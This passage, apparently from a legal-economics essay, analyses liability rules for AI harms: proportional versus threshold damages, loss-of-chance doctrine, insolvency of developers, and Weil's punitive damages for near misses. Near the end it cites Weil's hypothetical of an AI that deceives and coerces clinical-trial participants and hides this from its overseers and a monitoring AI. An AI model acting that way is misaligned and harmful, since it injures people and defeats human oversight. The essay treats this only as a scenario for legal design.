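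That approach would work badly for AI. Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, warns that it could support liability whenever someone carelessly exposes others to a risk, even if no harm follows. Suppose the scammers in the running example contacted a million people and defrauded 100 of them. All one million people would have a claim, because each lost some chance of avoiding the fraud.

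It also leaves unclear when a victim can sue. Gregg was still alive when the Lords decided his case, so nobody knew whether the delay would kill him. The Institute's draft takes no position on whether such a patient may sue before the outcome is known, or must do so to meet a filing deadline. A drafter can avoid both problems by treating the actual harm as the injury and multiplying the damages for it by c.

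### Which fraction to award

Courts and commentators have derived several fractions from figures like those in *Herskovits*. The comparison below uses 100 patients with the same risks. With proper care, 61 would die and 39 would survive. With careless treatment, 75 would die, so the carelessness causes 14 deaths, or $14 million in harm if each death is a loss of $1 million. The table shows what the doctor would pay if the families of all 75 sued.

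| Fraction of the loss | Question it answers | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 14/100 = 14% | What share of all the patients did the carelessness kill? | $10.5 million |
| 14/75 = 19% | What share of the patients who died did it kill? | $14 million |
| 14/39 = 36% | What share of the patients who would have survived did it kill? | $26.9 million |

Only 14/75 makes total damages equal the harm, which is what deterrence requires. This fraction is the probability of causation, (r₁ − r₀)/r₁, and Simons calls this the ratio method. The 14% would give the right total if the 25 survivors could also collect it, but they have suffered no death to compensate. The 36% would give the right total if only the 39 patients who would have survived with proper care could sue, but nobody can identify them.

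A few courts would award 39%, the patient's whole chance of survival with proper care, on the ground that the patient did die. That would cost the doctor about $29 million.

Almost all American courts use the 14%, which Simons calls the subtraction method. It follows from treating the lost chance as the injury, since the patient's chance of survival fell by 14 percentage points. Simons replies that by trial everyone knows that the patient died, so the court should disregard the 25% chance that the patient would have lived. Simons found no decision that explicitly compared the two methods. They give the same answer when the negligence removes the victim's last chance, so in many cases the choice makes little difference. In *Matsuyama*, both give 37.5% if the final risk of death was 100%. If it was 95%, the subtraction method gives 32.5% and the other gives 34%.

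Because most AI harms are rare, the choice of method could decide whether the developer pays a noticeable amount. If scammers contact a million people, the running example's model raises each person's risk of losing $1 million from 60 in a million to 100 in a million. Subtraction gives 40 in a million, so each of the 100 expected victims would receive $40 and the developer would pay $4,000 in total. The ratio method gives 40%, or $400,000 for each victim and $40 million in total. A drafter who copies the wording of a loss-of-chance case could therefore accidentally write a rule that imposes almost no liability.

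The 36% method has the opposite fault. If a patient had a 1% chance of survival and a careless doctor eliminated it, the method would award full damages, even though such carelessness would cause only one in 100 of these deaths.

### One-sided and symmetric rules

Most states that award partial damages when c is below 50% still award full damages when c is above 50%. In *McBride v. United States* (1972), for example, negligent treatment raised a heart patient's risk of death from 15% to between 30% and 35%. That puts c between 50% and 57%, and the plaintiff received full damages.

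A one-sided rule like this makes defendants pay too much on average. Suppose a developer faces 100 claims with a c of 30% and 100 with a c of 70%, each for $1 million. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | Claims at 30% | Claims at 70% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the developer caused | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Threshold rule | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One-sided partial damages | 30 | 100 | 130 |
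| Symmetric partial damages | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The threshold rule's two errors cancel out, but the one-sided rule corrects only the error that favors the developer. If every value of c from zero to 100% were equally common, the developer would pay for 25% more harm than it caused under a one-sided rule.

The one-sided rule also keeps about half of the sudden drop in liability when the probability of causation falls to 50%. In the earlier example of a developer with 60 background frauds, one more safeguard reduced total frauds from 121 to 120, and the bill under the threshold rule fell from $121 million to zero. Under a one-sided rule, it would fall to $60 million.

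Legislators may still prefer a one-sided rule because it takes nothing from victims who can already recover full damages. This advantage is largest where many cases have a c above 50%, but the rule also overcharges developers most there. If nearly all of a developer's cases fall below 50%, a symmetric rule would cost victims very little.

Courts have seldom adopted a symmetric rule. Pressman found only one decision that expressly did so, *Scafidi v. Seiler* (1990), in which the New Jersey Supreme Court applied partial damages to medical negligence cases involving a preexisting condition, whatever the patient's original chances. A Missouri trial judge reached a similar result without announcing a general rule. The patient's chance of survival had fallen from 60% to 3%, and the judge awarded 57% of full damages, the figure the subtraction method gives. The ratio method would have given 57/97,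 or 59%. Maryland's highest court said that if a patient who loses a 49% chance receives 49% of the damages, one who loses a 51% chance perhaps ought to receive 51%, but that this would require changing the state's wrongful-death statute. A legislature that wants a symmetric rule for AI deaths may have to amend such statutes too.

Pressman proposes the ratio method for all torts, with partial damages both below and above 50%, for the sake of consistency. If it is right to charge a careless doctor for the probability that the carelessness killed a patient, it is hard to explain why a pesticide maker should pay nothing when c is 44%, or why a doctor should pay in full when c is 55%. Several states rejected partial damages because their courts could not find a principle that would confine the doctrine to medicine, but Pressman argues that no such principle is needed.

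Courts and scholars have defended the limit to medicine on the ground that medicine has better statistics, such as survival rates for each stage of a cancer. Pressman replies that a judge can check the data in each case, and that even if only 1% of other cases had good data, that would be no reason to exclude them. Another defense is that doctors, unlike drivers or shopkeepers, undertake to give people the best possible chance. Pressman thinks other duties of care serve the same purpose, and Simons, who would keep the limit, also finds this defense unpersuasive.

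Simons relies more on the problem of recurring misses, which affects medical patients with poor prospects but not most other negligence claimants. Pressman answers that recurring misses also happen elsewhere, such as when a pesticide raises a cancer risk from 1% to 1.8%. For other groups, c is always above 50%, so defendants always pay too much. AI developers are likely to have recurring cases of both kinds, so Pressman's argument on this point fits them well.

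The practical objection is harder to answer. Simons fears that courts would have to hold expensive inquiries into probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably. Pressman would let a judge refuse partial damages if the figures are too speculative, a test courts already apply to the amount of damages. The threshold rule would then apply, with full damages if c is above 50% and none if it is below. Whichever party would gain from partial damages, the claimant below 50% or the defendant above it, would therefore have to support the percentage.

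This fallback gives a defendant with a high c a good reason to produce data. But an AI developer that expects a c of 30% would gain from having no data, and it may be the only party that could have collected them. So the fallback is safe to use in AI cases only if the statute also penalizes missing records. Pressman leaves a full efficiency analysis to later work and does not predict whether total damages would rise or fall.

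### Bands, floors and upper limits

Nuclear workers' cancers resemble many AI harms because radiation adds to a risk people already face, and no test shows which cancers it caused. A report by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, drew on a 1995 meeting about estimating the probability that radiation at work had caused a cancer. At that time, a few countries with well-developed nuclear programs had schemes to compensate workers with these cancers, but most countries did not.

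British Nuclear Fuels, a state-owned company, set up Britain's scheme with its trade unions in 1982. Families of workers who had died of cancer had sued the company, and some of the cases had gone on for more than five years. The Central Trade Union Committee's *The Compensation Scheme for Radiation Linked Diseases* (2026), an update for union members, describes how the scheme works. Assessors use the worker's radiation dose record to estimate the probability that exposure at work caused the disease. The scheme pays if this probability is at least 20%, and higher probabilities usually bring higher payments. The unions have also negotiated "generosity" factors that tilt the assessment in the worker's favour. The scheme excludes a cancer if there is no convincing evidence that radiation can cause it.

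A statute for AI could set damages in similar bands, for example by awarding 35% of the loss when c is at least 30% but below 40%, 45% when c is at least 40% but below 50%, and so on. Two experts who put c at 41% and 48% would then not need to resolve their disagreement, because both estimates lead to the same award. The disadvantage is a small jump in the award at the edge of each band. In the running example, the developer would pay $45 million at 100 frauds. If it prevented one of them, c would fall to 39.4% and damages to about $35 million, so the developer would save about $10 million by preventing $1 million of harm. Bands therefore suit an administrative scheme that handles many small claims better than a court that has a good study.

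A floor saves the cost of handling weak claims, but it also repeats the threshold rule's main fault on a smaller scale. With a 20% floor, a developer with a 15% probability of causation (c) in each of 1,000 claims for $1 million would pay nothing, even though it would be expected to have caused $150 million of the harm.

The United States chose a different design when Congress passed a law in 2000 to compensate people who developed cancer after working in the nuclear weapons program. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002) set out how the Department of Labor should assess whether radiation at work caused the cancer. The compensation program keeps a 50% test and pays a fixed sum of $150,000 plus medical care. But it applies the test to the upper 99% credibility limit, the value that the true probability has only a 1% chance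 of exceeding given the uncertainty in the estimate.

This rule favors workers most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the best estimate is that radiation added 20% to a worker's risk, so c is 0.2/1.2, or 17%. If the upper limit of the uncertainty range is an added risk of 100%, c at that limit is 50% and the worker receives the full payment. If better research lowered the upper limit to an added risk of 50%, c at that limit would be 33% and the worker would receive nothing, even though the best estimate had not changed.

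A government may reasonably accept this for people it exposed to radiation, often without adequate records. As a liability rule for AI developers, it would charge them far more than the harm they caused. If the pooled laboratory results of Hong and colleagues are treated as a relative risk, c is 30%. The top of the 95% interval gives 62%, and a 99% limit would be higher, so a court using the American test would award full damages.

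The rule would at least reward developers for research that narrows the uncertainty. A drafter can get some of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks by normally using the best estimate of c, and assuming a value unfavorable to the developer only where the developer failed to keep records.

### A specimen clause

The clause below is for a negligence statute. For strict liability, the drafter would replace "carelessness" with "supply of the model". Each element is in italics, followed by the reason for it.

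1. *The claimant must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they suffered a loss covered by this Act, that the developer was careless, and that such carelessness can cause this kind of loss.* The threshold rule gives better incentives for disputes about the developer's own conduct. The last requirement keeps out claims based on risks that may not exist.

2. *If it is uncertain whether the carelessness caused the loss, the court must award the loss multiplied by the probability that it did. This applies whether the probability is above or below 50%.* The injury is the loss itself, so people who were only exposed to a risk have no claim. The second sentence makes the rule symmetric.

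3. *That probability is the risk of the loss with the carelessness, minus the risk without it, divided by the risk with it. The court must use the risks of people in the claimant's position and adjust the result for evidence about the particular case.* This prevents courts from using the subtraction method. They may still depart from the formula if there is evidence that the carelessness hastened the loss or moved it from one person to another.

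4. *The court must not lower the probability because a wrongdoer could have obtained the same help from another developer that would be liable under this Act.* Otherwise, each of several careless developers could escape liability by pointing to the others. Help from a library or a search engine still counts as background.

5. *If the developer cannot produce a record that it could have kept at reasonable cost, the court must assume that the record would have shown that the person who caused or suffered the loss used the model.* Deleting logs would then cost the developer money.

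6. *If the evidence still does not support an estimate, the claimant must prove causation on the balance of probabilities.* This is Pressman's fallback. It comes after the rule on records so that a developer cannot trigger it by keeping none.

7. *A claimant who sues alone receives nothing if the probability is below 10%. This limit does not apply to claims that a court hears together.* At 5%, a single $1 million claim is worth $50,000, which expert evidence could easily use up. A thousand such claims can share one study, and the developer would owe $50 million in total.

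8. *No other rule that presumes causation or relaxes its proof applies. The court may then reduce the award for the claimant's own fault, but not because of a fact that it has already used to lower the probability.* Without the first sentence, a lenient court could presume causation and award the whole loss. The second sentence prevents double counting.

If several developers could have caused the loss, each would pay according to the probability that it did. The statute would need another clause to make companies in the same supply chain jointly liable for their chain's share.

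The 10% floor is a judgment about litigation costs, and a legislature with better figures should change it. The floor is lower than the British scheme's because careful monitoring or filtering may prevent only a small part of the harm. In the running example, careless monitoring caused 10 of the 100 frauds. With a 20% floor, the developer would not be liable for them if the victims sued separately.

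### The American Law Institute's project

American courts may get guidance on these questions before legislatures act. According to the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page, its Council approved a project on the subject in October 2024. The law professors Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan are drafting it. Ramakrishnan made the argument for negligence discussed earlier. Their advisers include judges, academics, practicing lawyers, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

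The Institute usually restates what courts have already decided, but there are too few AI cases for that, so Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are writing "Principles" that apply existing tort law to AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the project's scope as bodily injury and property damage. That covers the suits over deaths and shootings, but probably not the purely financial losses in the fraud example.

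In a May 2026 interview, published as Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Geistfeld said that the drafters had not yet worked through causation in depth and that he expected it to be among the hardest and most contentious issues. He saw the closest parallels in drug side effects, toxic exposure and medical malpractice, where courts already have to work with probabilities. He argued that if victims can never prove causation, the developer in effect owes them no duty, but he did not want to excuse claimants from proof merely because it is difficult.

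Geistfeld uses the same argument to defend the loss-of-chance doctrine. As Pressman describes it, a careless doctor could not avoid liability by pointing to the patient's existing illness, but the court would consider the illness when setting damages. If the project adopted this approach, a developer could not use background risk to defeat a claim, but could use it to reduce the award. Courts could then award partial damages for AI harms without openly changing the standard of proof. Pressman objects that this would still relax the standard. Geistfeld would also keep full damages for patients who would probably have recovered with proper care, so a rule based on his approach would be one-sided.

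Nothing public shows which approach the drafters will take. When Geistfeld gave the interview, they were finishing a first set of materials for a meeting with the advisers in late June. Each part then needs approval from the Institute's Council and a vote of its members. In early December 2026, the drafts were still available only to members and project participants. Geistfeld expects the project to take about a decade, though courts sometimes cite the Institute's preliminary drafts.

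## When the loss exceeds what the developer can pay

The calculations so far assume that the developer can pay whatever it owes. But an epidemic started with a model's help, or a long blackout, could cost more than the developer owns. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if its assets and insurance cannot cover a judgment in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 liability than a $30,000 one.

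### The asset cap

Let w be everything the developer has available to pay damages, including insurance. It pays the award or w, whichever is smaller:

- Threshold rule: payment = the smaller of w and L if c > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- Proportional liability: payment = the smaller of w and c × L.

Suppose that w is $10 billion and that a disaster causes a loss of $100 billion. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

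| c | Threshold rule: owes | Threshold rule: pays | Proportional liability: owes | Proportional liability: pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

For a loss this large, the choice of rule affects the payment only if c is 50% or less. The developer then pays nothing under all-or-nothing liability. Proportional liability makes it pay something, but here it can pay only a third of the $30 billion it owes. If c is above 50%, the developer loses everything under either rule.

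Once the award reaches w, extra harm costs the developer nothing. If the disaster did $200 billion of damage instead of $100 billion, the developer would still pay $10 billion at most, so it has no financial reason to install a safeguard that would halve the damage. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so further deaths would not affect its finances.

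Proportional liability reaches the cap at a larger loss, w/c instead of w. With w at $10 billion and c at 60%, that is about $16.7 billion. Reducing a loss from $15 billion to $12 billion would therefore save the developer $1.8 billion under proportional liability and nothing under the threshold rule. This advantage disappears when the loss is many times larger than the developer's assets.

The cap also encourages developers to release models they should hold back. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion. But a developer that can pay at most $10 billion would expect to pay only $100 million, even if victims could always prove causation. It would therefore gain from releasing the model if the release were worth more than $100 million to it.

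### Care by a party with limited assets

Economists have often argued that negligence works better than strict liability when a party may be insolvent, because taking due care removes liability completely instead of only making it less likely. Even a fairly poor party therefore has a strong reason to take care.

The argument depends on the assumption that a careless party pays even for accidents that due care would not have prevented. Grady and Kahan pointed out that tort law does not require this. Ben-Shahar describes Kahan's example of a stadium that should have a 10-foot fence but has a 9-foot one. The owner owes damages for a ball that crosses at a height between 9 and 10 feet, but not for one that flies higher. If the fence is only an inch too low, raising it barely reduces the owner's liability, so the strong incentive to meet the standard disappears.

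Stremitzer and Tabbach compare rules for a party that may be insolvent, including cases in which the court cannot tell how high the ball flew. Suppose that a party has a 50% chance of causing an accident with a loss of 100, and that care reduces the chance to 40%. Assume for now that care takes effort equivalent to 8 but no money, so it does not reduce w. Care prevents 10 of expected harm, so the party should take it. If it doesn't, c is 20%, as in the earlier example with the same two risks.

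| Rule | Expected liability without care | Expected liability with care | Party takes care if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, full damages for every accident | 50% of w, up to 50 | 0 | w is at least 16 |
| Negligence, proportional liability | 50% of w, up to 10 | 0 | w is at least 16 |
| Negligence, full damages when the court knows that carelessness caused the accident | 10% of w, up to 10 | 0 | w is at least 80 |
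| Strict liability, full damages | 50% of w, up to 50 | 40% of w, up to 40 | w is at least 80 |
| Negligence, threshold rule | 0 | 0 | Never |

Under strict liability, care reduces the chance of losing w by only 10 percentage points, so it is worth its cost of 8 only if w is at least 80. Under the threshold rule, the party never pays when c is 20%, however rich it is.

A party needs the same assets to have enough reason to take care under proportional liability, where the award is 20, as under full damages, where it is 100. Under both rules, a careless party with assets of 16 loses all of them in half of all cases, and that expected loss of 8 is just enough to make care worthwhile. Being unable to pay the rest of a larger award doesn't weaken the party's incentive to take care.

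Stremitzer and Tabbach give a formula for the smallest assets that make a party take due care under either of these two rules, if the court sets the standard of care correctly. When care does not cost money, it is

the largest value of (cost of due care − cost of the care taken) / probability of an accident with the care taken

In the example, a party that takes no care saves 8 and has a 50% chance of an accident, so the minimum is 8/0.5 = 16. They suggest that regulators could use the formula to set minimum capital or insurance requirements.

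AI safeguards usually cost money, so a developer close to insolvency partly pays for them with money that would otherwise be left for its victims. In the example, this reduces the assets needed under strict liability from 80 to 48 but does not change the figures for negligence.

### Why better evidence can weaken deterrence

With proportional liability, a party with assets of 50 takes care if the court knows only the probabilities, but not if the court can identify which accidents its carelessness caused, because it then pays up to 50 in 10% of cases instead of 20 in 50% of cases. Stremitzer and Tabbach therefore argue that courts should usually rely on statistics and discourage evidence about causation in individual cases, even if that evidence is free. They call the rule for known causes "threshold liability", which is different from the threshold rule with its 50% cut-off.

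Suppose there were ten disasters like the $100 billion one, each involving a different developer with $10 billion and a c of 30%. If perfect evidence identified the three responsible developers, they would pay a total of $30 billion. Without that evidence, proportional liability would make all ten pay everything they had, a total of $100 billion. Victims would receive more, but seven companies would go bankrupt over disasters they did not cause.

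This argument is a poor reason to let AI developers delete their logs. The model assumes that courts already know the relevant probabilities, but courts need logs to estimate c. They can also use logs to determine whether a developer was careless, and the developer can use them to prevent future accidents. The argument is a better reason not to spend heavily on evidence about one claimant when good statistics already exist.

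### Courts that demand too much care

Hindsight bias may lead a court to think, after a disaster, that the danger was more obvious than it was. Stremitzer and Tabbach model this bias as a court setting the standard of due care too high.

In the example, suppose care costing 15 would reduce the risk to 39%. Compared with care costing 8, it costs 7 more and prevents only 1 more in expected harm, so the party should not take it, but a biased court requires it. The table shows what a party that can pay in full would spend on care and expect to pay in damages.

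| Care taken | Accident risk | Total cost with full damages for every accident | Total cost with proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 11 |
| 8 | 40% | 48 | 9 |
| 15 | 39% | 15 | 15 |

With full damages, the party spends 15 to escape a much larger liability. Under proportional liability, if it spends 8, the probability by the court's standard that its "carelessness" caused an accident is (40 − 39)/40, or 2.5%. It therefore expects to pay only 1 in damages and stays at the efficient level of care.

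Proportional liability also works better here for parties with few assets. With full damages, a party with assets below 30 takes no care, because it would rather risk losing everything than spend 15. Under proportional liability, where damages are smaller, a party takes the efficient level of care if it has at least 18.

*Negligence-Based Proportional Liability* uses this result to criticize American courts that resolve doubts about causation in the claimant's favor. It argues that this practice contributes to defensive medicine and, where courts have hindsight bias or defendants lack assets, to more injuries. AI developers could become similarly defensive. After a shooting, a court might decide that the developer should have reported every ambiguous message about weapons to the police. If developers owed full damages for any shooting that followed an unreported message, they might report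 thousands of harmless users. Under proportional liability, they would owe only for the few shootings that the extra reports would have prevented.

If courts demand too little care, proportional liability cannot correct the mistake, because a party that meets the standard pays nothing. Strict liability then works better when the party can pay in full, because it gives the party a reason to take more care than courts require. When the party has fewer assets, either rule may work better.

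### Losses that dwarf the developer's assets

The model makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There is one possible injurer, which cares only about its average costs.
- An accident always causes the same loss, and care affects only its probability.
- The court knows how likely an accident is at each level of care.
- Carelessness never prevents an accident.
- Lawsuits cost nothing.

The assumption of a fixed loss matters most for catastrophes. Some AI safeguards limit damage, for example by shutting down a malfunctioning agent within an hour instead of a day. If even the smaller loss would bankrupt the developer, neither rule rewards the faster shutdown. The court is also unlikely to know the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

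Even if all the assumptions hold, the developer expects to lose at most p × w in damages, where p is the probability of a disaster if it takes no care. Rules that impose damages only after a disaster therefore cannot make it worthwhile to spend more than p × w on prevention.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and $2 billion of safety work would halve that chance. The work prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so due care requires it. But a developer with only $10 billion in assets expects to lose just $100 million by skipping the work, whether damages are full or proportional, so it would skip it. Under either rule, the developer would need $200 billion in assets for the work to be worthwhile. Under the threshold rule, it would skip the work even then, because c is exactly 50%, not above it.

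### Mass harm under negligence and strict liability

Ramakrishnan uses insolvency as an argument against strict liability for catastrophic misuse or malfunctions of AI. In the article's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a safer way or a more dangerous but more profitable way. Either release has a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage after the safer release and $5 trillion after the more dangerous one. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer release, because it might then persuade a jury that it took reasonable care and so keep its assets.

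According to the article, negligence also lets a developer's chief lawyer tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards may save the company from bankruptcy. The lawyer cannot make that argument under strict liability, so engineers and business staff, who may be less attentive to such risks, gain influence. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would keep this benefit even if, after a model malfunctions, courts made developers prove that they had been careful, because developers would still have some chance of winning.

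This argument works only if courts are willing to ask whether a release was careless. Weil doubts they will. After a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the driver needed such a large car. Known best practices for AI may also be inadequate, so a developer could follow all of them and still release something very dangerous. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already consider it negligent to sell a product that is too dangerous to sell at all, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania decision about a drug. If that is right, negligence can cover the decision to release a model.

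However, the incentive can't exceed p × w. If the developer has $500 billion, the safer release can save it at most 1% of that, or $5 billion. If the dangerous release earns $6 billion more, the developer will choose it, even though it adds $40 billion in expected harm. Hindsight bias weakens the incentive further. If a jury would certainly find the dangerous release negligent and has an 80% chance of finding the safer one negligent too, the safer release saves only $1 billion.

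Ramakrishnan gives another example in which the choice between the threshold rule and proportional liability matters. A developer has $5 billion, and a disaster would cost $200 billion. It can choose among three safety programs:

| Safety program | Cost | Risk of disaster | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million |
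| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, because it prevents $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced one and costs $150 million more. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program if victims can always prove causation.

Now suppose that liability depends on negligence and the court requires the advanced program. Under proportional liability, a developer with only the basic program has a c of 50%, so it would owe $100 billion and lose its entire $5 billion. Including expected damages, the basic program costs $60 million, so the developer chooses the advanced one for $50 million. Under the threshold rule, a c of exactly 50% is too low for liability, so the developer chooses the basic program, which costs only $10 million.

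If the court instead requires the comprehensive program, the developer chooses the basic one under either rule, because $60 million is less than $200 million. By Stremitzer and Tabbach's formula, the developer would need $30 billion in assets for compliance to be worthwhile. A court that demands the best program gets less safety from this developer than a court that applies proportional liability and demands only the advanced program. Stremitzer and Tabbach cite a 2008 paper in which Juan-José Ganuza and Fernando Gomez make the general argument for lower standards of care when defendants have limited assets.

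### How much developers can pay

The leading developers have far more than $10 billion. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. If all that money were available to victims, it could cover a $100 billion disaster, and the two rules would differ in the usual way. At a c of 60%, the developer would pay $100 billion under all-or-nothing liability and $60 billion under proportional liability. At a c of 30%, it would pay nothing under the first rule and $30 billion under the second.

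A company's market value is a poor measure of w. Mint reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, people familiar with the matter expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Much of that value depends on future profits. A developer could sell new shares to pay a judgment if investors still expected those profits, but a disaster might destroy their confidence just when the company needed the money. The risk of losing this value gives shareholders a reason for caution, but they would lose it whichever rule the court used.

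Victims may have to share the money with other creditors. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centers, worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Some are conditional, so the cost could be lower. If Anthropic went bankrupt, suppliers could claim compensation for broken contracts. Suppose that victims are owed $1 trillion and suppliers $300 billion, and the two groups share $130 billion in proportion to their claims. Each group would receive 10% of what it is owed, so victims would get $100 billion. Lenders with a right to specific assets could take those assets first.

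Limited liability can reduce w further. Shareholders normally risk only the money they invested, so a parent company does not usually owe its subsidiary's debts. A rich technology group could therefore release a dangerous model through a subsidiary with only $1 billion. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the owners have other assets and can control what the company does. A statute could achieve the same result more reliably by making a parent company liable for models it funds or controls.

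AI agents could eventually divide assets into even smaller amounts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own but AI systems would run. Each could own property and be sued in its own name. This would make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent, and owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But separate ownership would also protect the owner's other property. If an algorithmic corporation with $50,000 caused a $1 million loss, its victim might collect only $50,000 under either rule, even with a c of 100%.

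### Four reasons victims go unpaid

Harm is non-compensable when damages for it cannot in practice be paid, whether because of insolvency or for another reason. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, separates a party's inability to pay from the chance that nobody will sue it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists had often used the same terms for both problems, and propose distinguishing the two.

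Being unable to pay in full affects a developer's incentives differently from having a chance of escaping a lawsuit. Suppose that one developer is certain to be sued but can pay only $10 billion of a $100 billion loss, while another can pay in full but has only a 10% chance of being sued. Both expect to pay $10 billion. If the loss doubles, the insolvent developer still expects to pay $10 billion, while the solvent developer expects to pay $20 billion. A court could correct the solvent developer's incentive by multiplying damages by ten, but larger awards would not affect the insolvent developer, which would already lose everything it has.

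| Why victims go unpaid | Threshold rule | Proportional liability |
|---|---|---|
| The loss exceeds the developer's assets and insurance | Collects w if c is above 50%, otherwise nothing | Collects the smaller of w and c × L |
| Victims are too dispersed or not yet born | Collects only for those who can sue and find it worthwhile | The same, but with smaller claims above 50% and some claims below it |
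| The law does not count the loss | Nothing for that loss | Nothing for that loss |
| No claimant or court survives | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose a faulty model costs ten million people $50 each, for a total of $500 million. If c is 70%, each person could claim $50 under the threshold rule or $35 under proportional liability. If c is 30%, each could claim nothing under the threshold rule or $15 under proportional liability. Nobody would hire a lawyer for any of these amounts. A group lawsuit that could process claims for $20 each would be worthwhile under both rules at 70%, but under neither at 30%, because each claim would then be worth less than $20.

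People born after the harmful event can sometimes sue, as Judith Sindell did over a drug her mother had taken, but the developer may have closed or spent its money by the time they do. People who will live centuries from now cannot sue while the developer still exists, even if c is 90%.

**Losses without damages.** Both rules count only losses for which courts award damages. Suppose a cyberattack on a power grid destroys $2 billion of equipment and costs businesses $50 billion in lost sales, for which the court awards no damages. If c is 60%, the developer owes $2 billion under the threshold rule and $1.2 billion under proportional liability, although its expected share of the total harm is $31.2 billion. Weil gives election interference and the spread of misinformation as examples of harms for which nobody would be entitled to sue. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts award damages for some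 economic and emotional injuries when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, which would increase L under both rules.

If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Weil adds that a smaller catastrophe could still stop the courts from working. The developer would then pay nothing under either rule, even if it certainly caused the harm. To influence the developer's decisions, the law would have to impose costs before the catastrophe, for example through regulation, compulsory insurance or punitive damages for a smaller accident that reveals the danger.

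## Charging for catastrophic risk before it materializes

If no court can collect damages after a catastrophe, the law can try to collect them earlier. Gabriel Weil proposes doing this in near-miss cases, where a smaller, compensable harm reveals the risk of a much larger one. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, and base them on the catastrophe the developer risked.

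### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from the weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug then harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The accident reveals that the system was misaligned, meaning that it did not do what the people who deployed it wanted. They were lucky to find this out without much greater harm.

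Suppose the court finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with an average loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Courts normally award punitive damages only against malicious or reckless defendants. Weil would drop that requirement, because the aim is to make developers expect to pay for all the harm they risk, whatever their motives. Victims who received 200 times their loss would get a windfall. The developer's incentive depends on how much money it pays, not on who receives it, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers legislation to put part of the money into a fund for AI safety. Ramakrishnan lists the paper's latest version as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due in the *Oregon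 Law Review* in 2027.

### The formula

In a post for safety researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected non-compensable harm from the defendant's conduct.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
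- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the same conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury also reduce the catastrophic risk.
- EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

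Weighting by elasticity assigns more of the punitive damages to the accidents that reveal most about the catastrophe. Suppose that N is $1 billion and that a model has an expected compensable harm of $2 million, half from deceiving its overseers and half from faulty medical advice. The elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for medical advice, so the average is 0.6. For each dollar they lost, victims of the deception would receive $833 in punitive damages (500 × 1/0.6) and victims of the medical advice $167 (500 × 0.2/0.6). The developer expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, and it saves most by working to prevent deception.

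Weil suggests estimating N by evaluating each pathway through which the model could cause a catastrophe. Evaluators would estimate the probability that the model is capable of causing it, and then the probability that a capable model would do so. If these are 10% and 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe through that pathway is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from the pathways they identify gives a minimum for N, because they may have missed some.

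N is the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the model, using the information the developer had or should have had. The near miss can help evaluators choose which pathways to study, but it should not change the probabilities they assign to those pathways.

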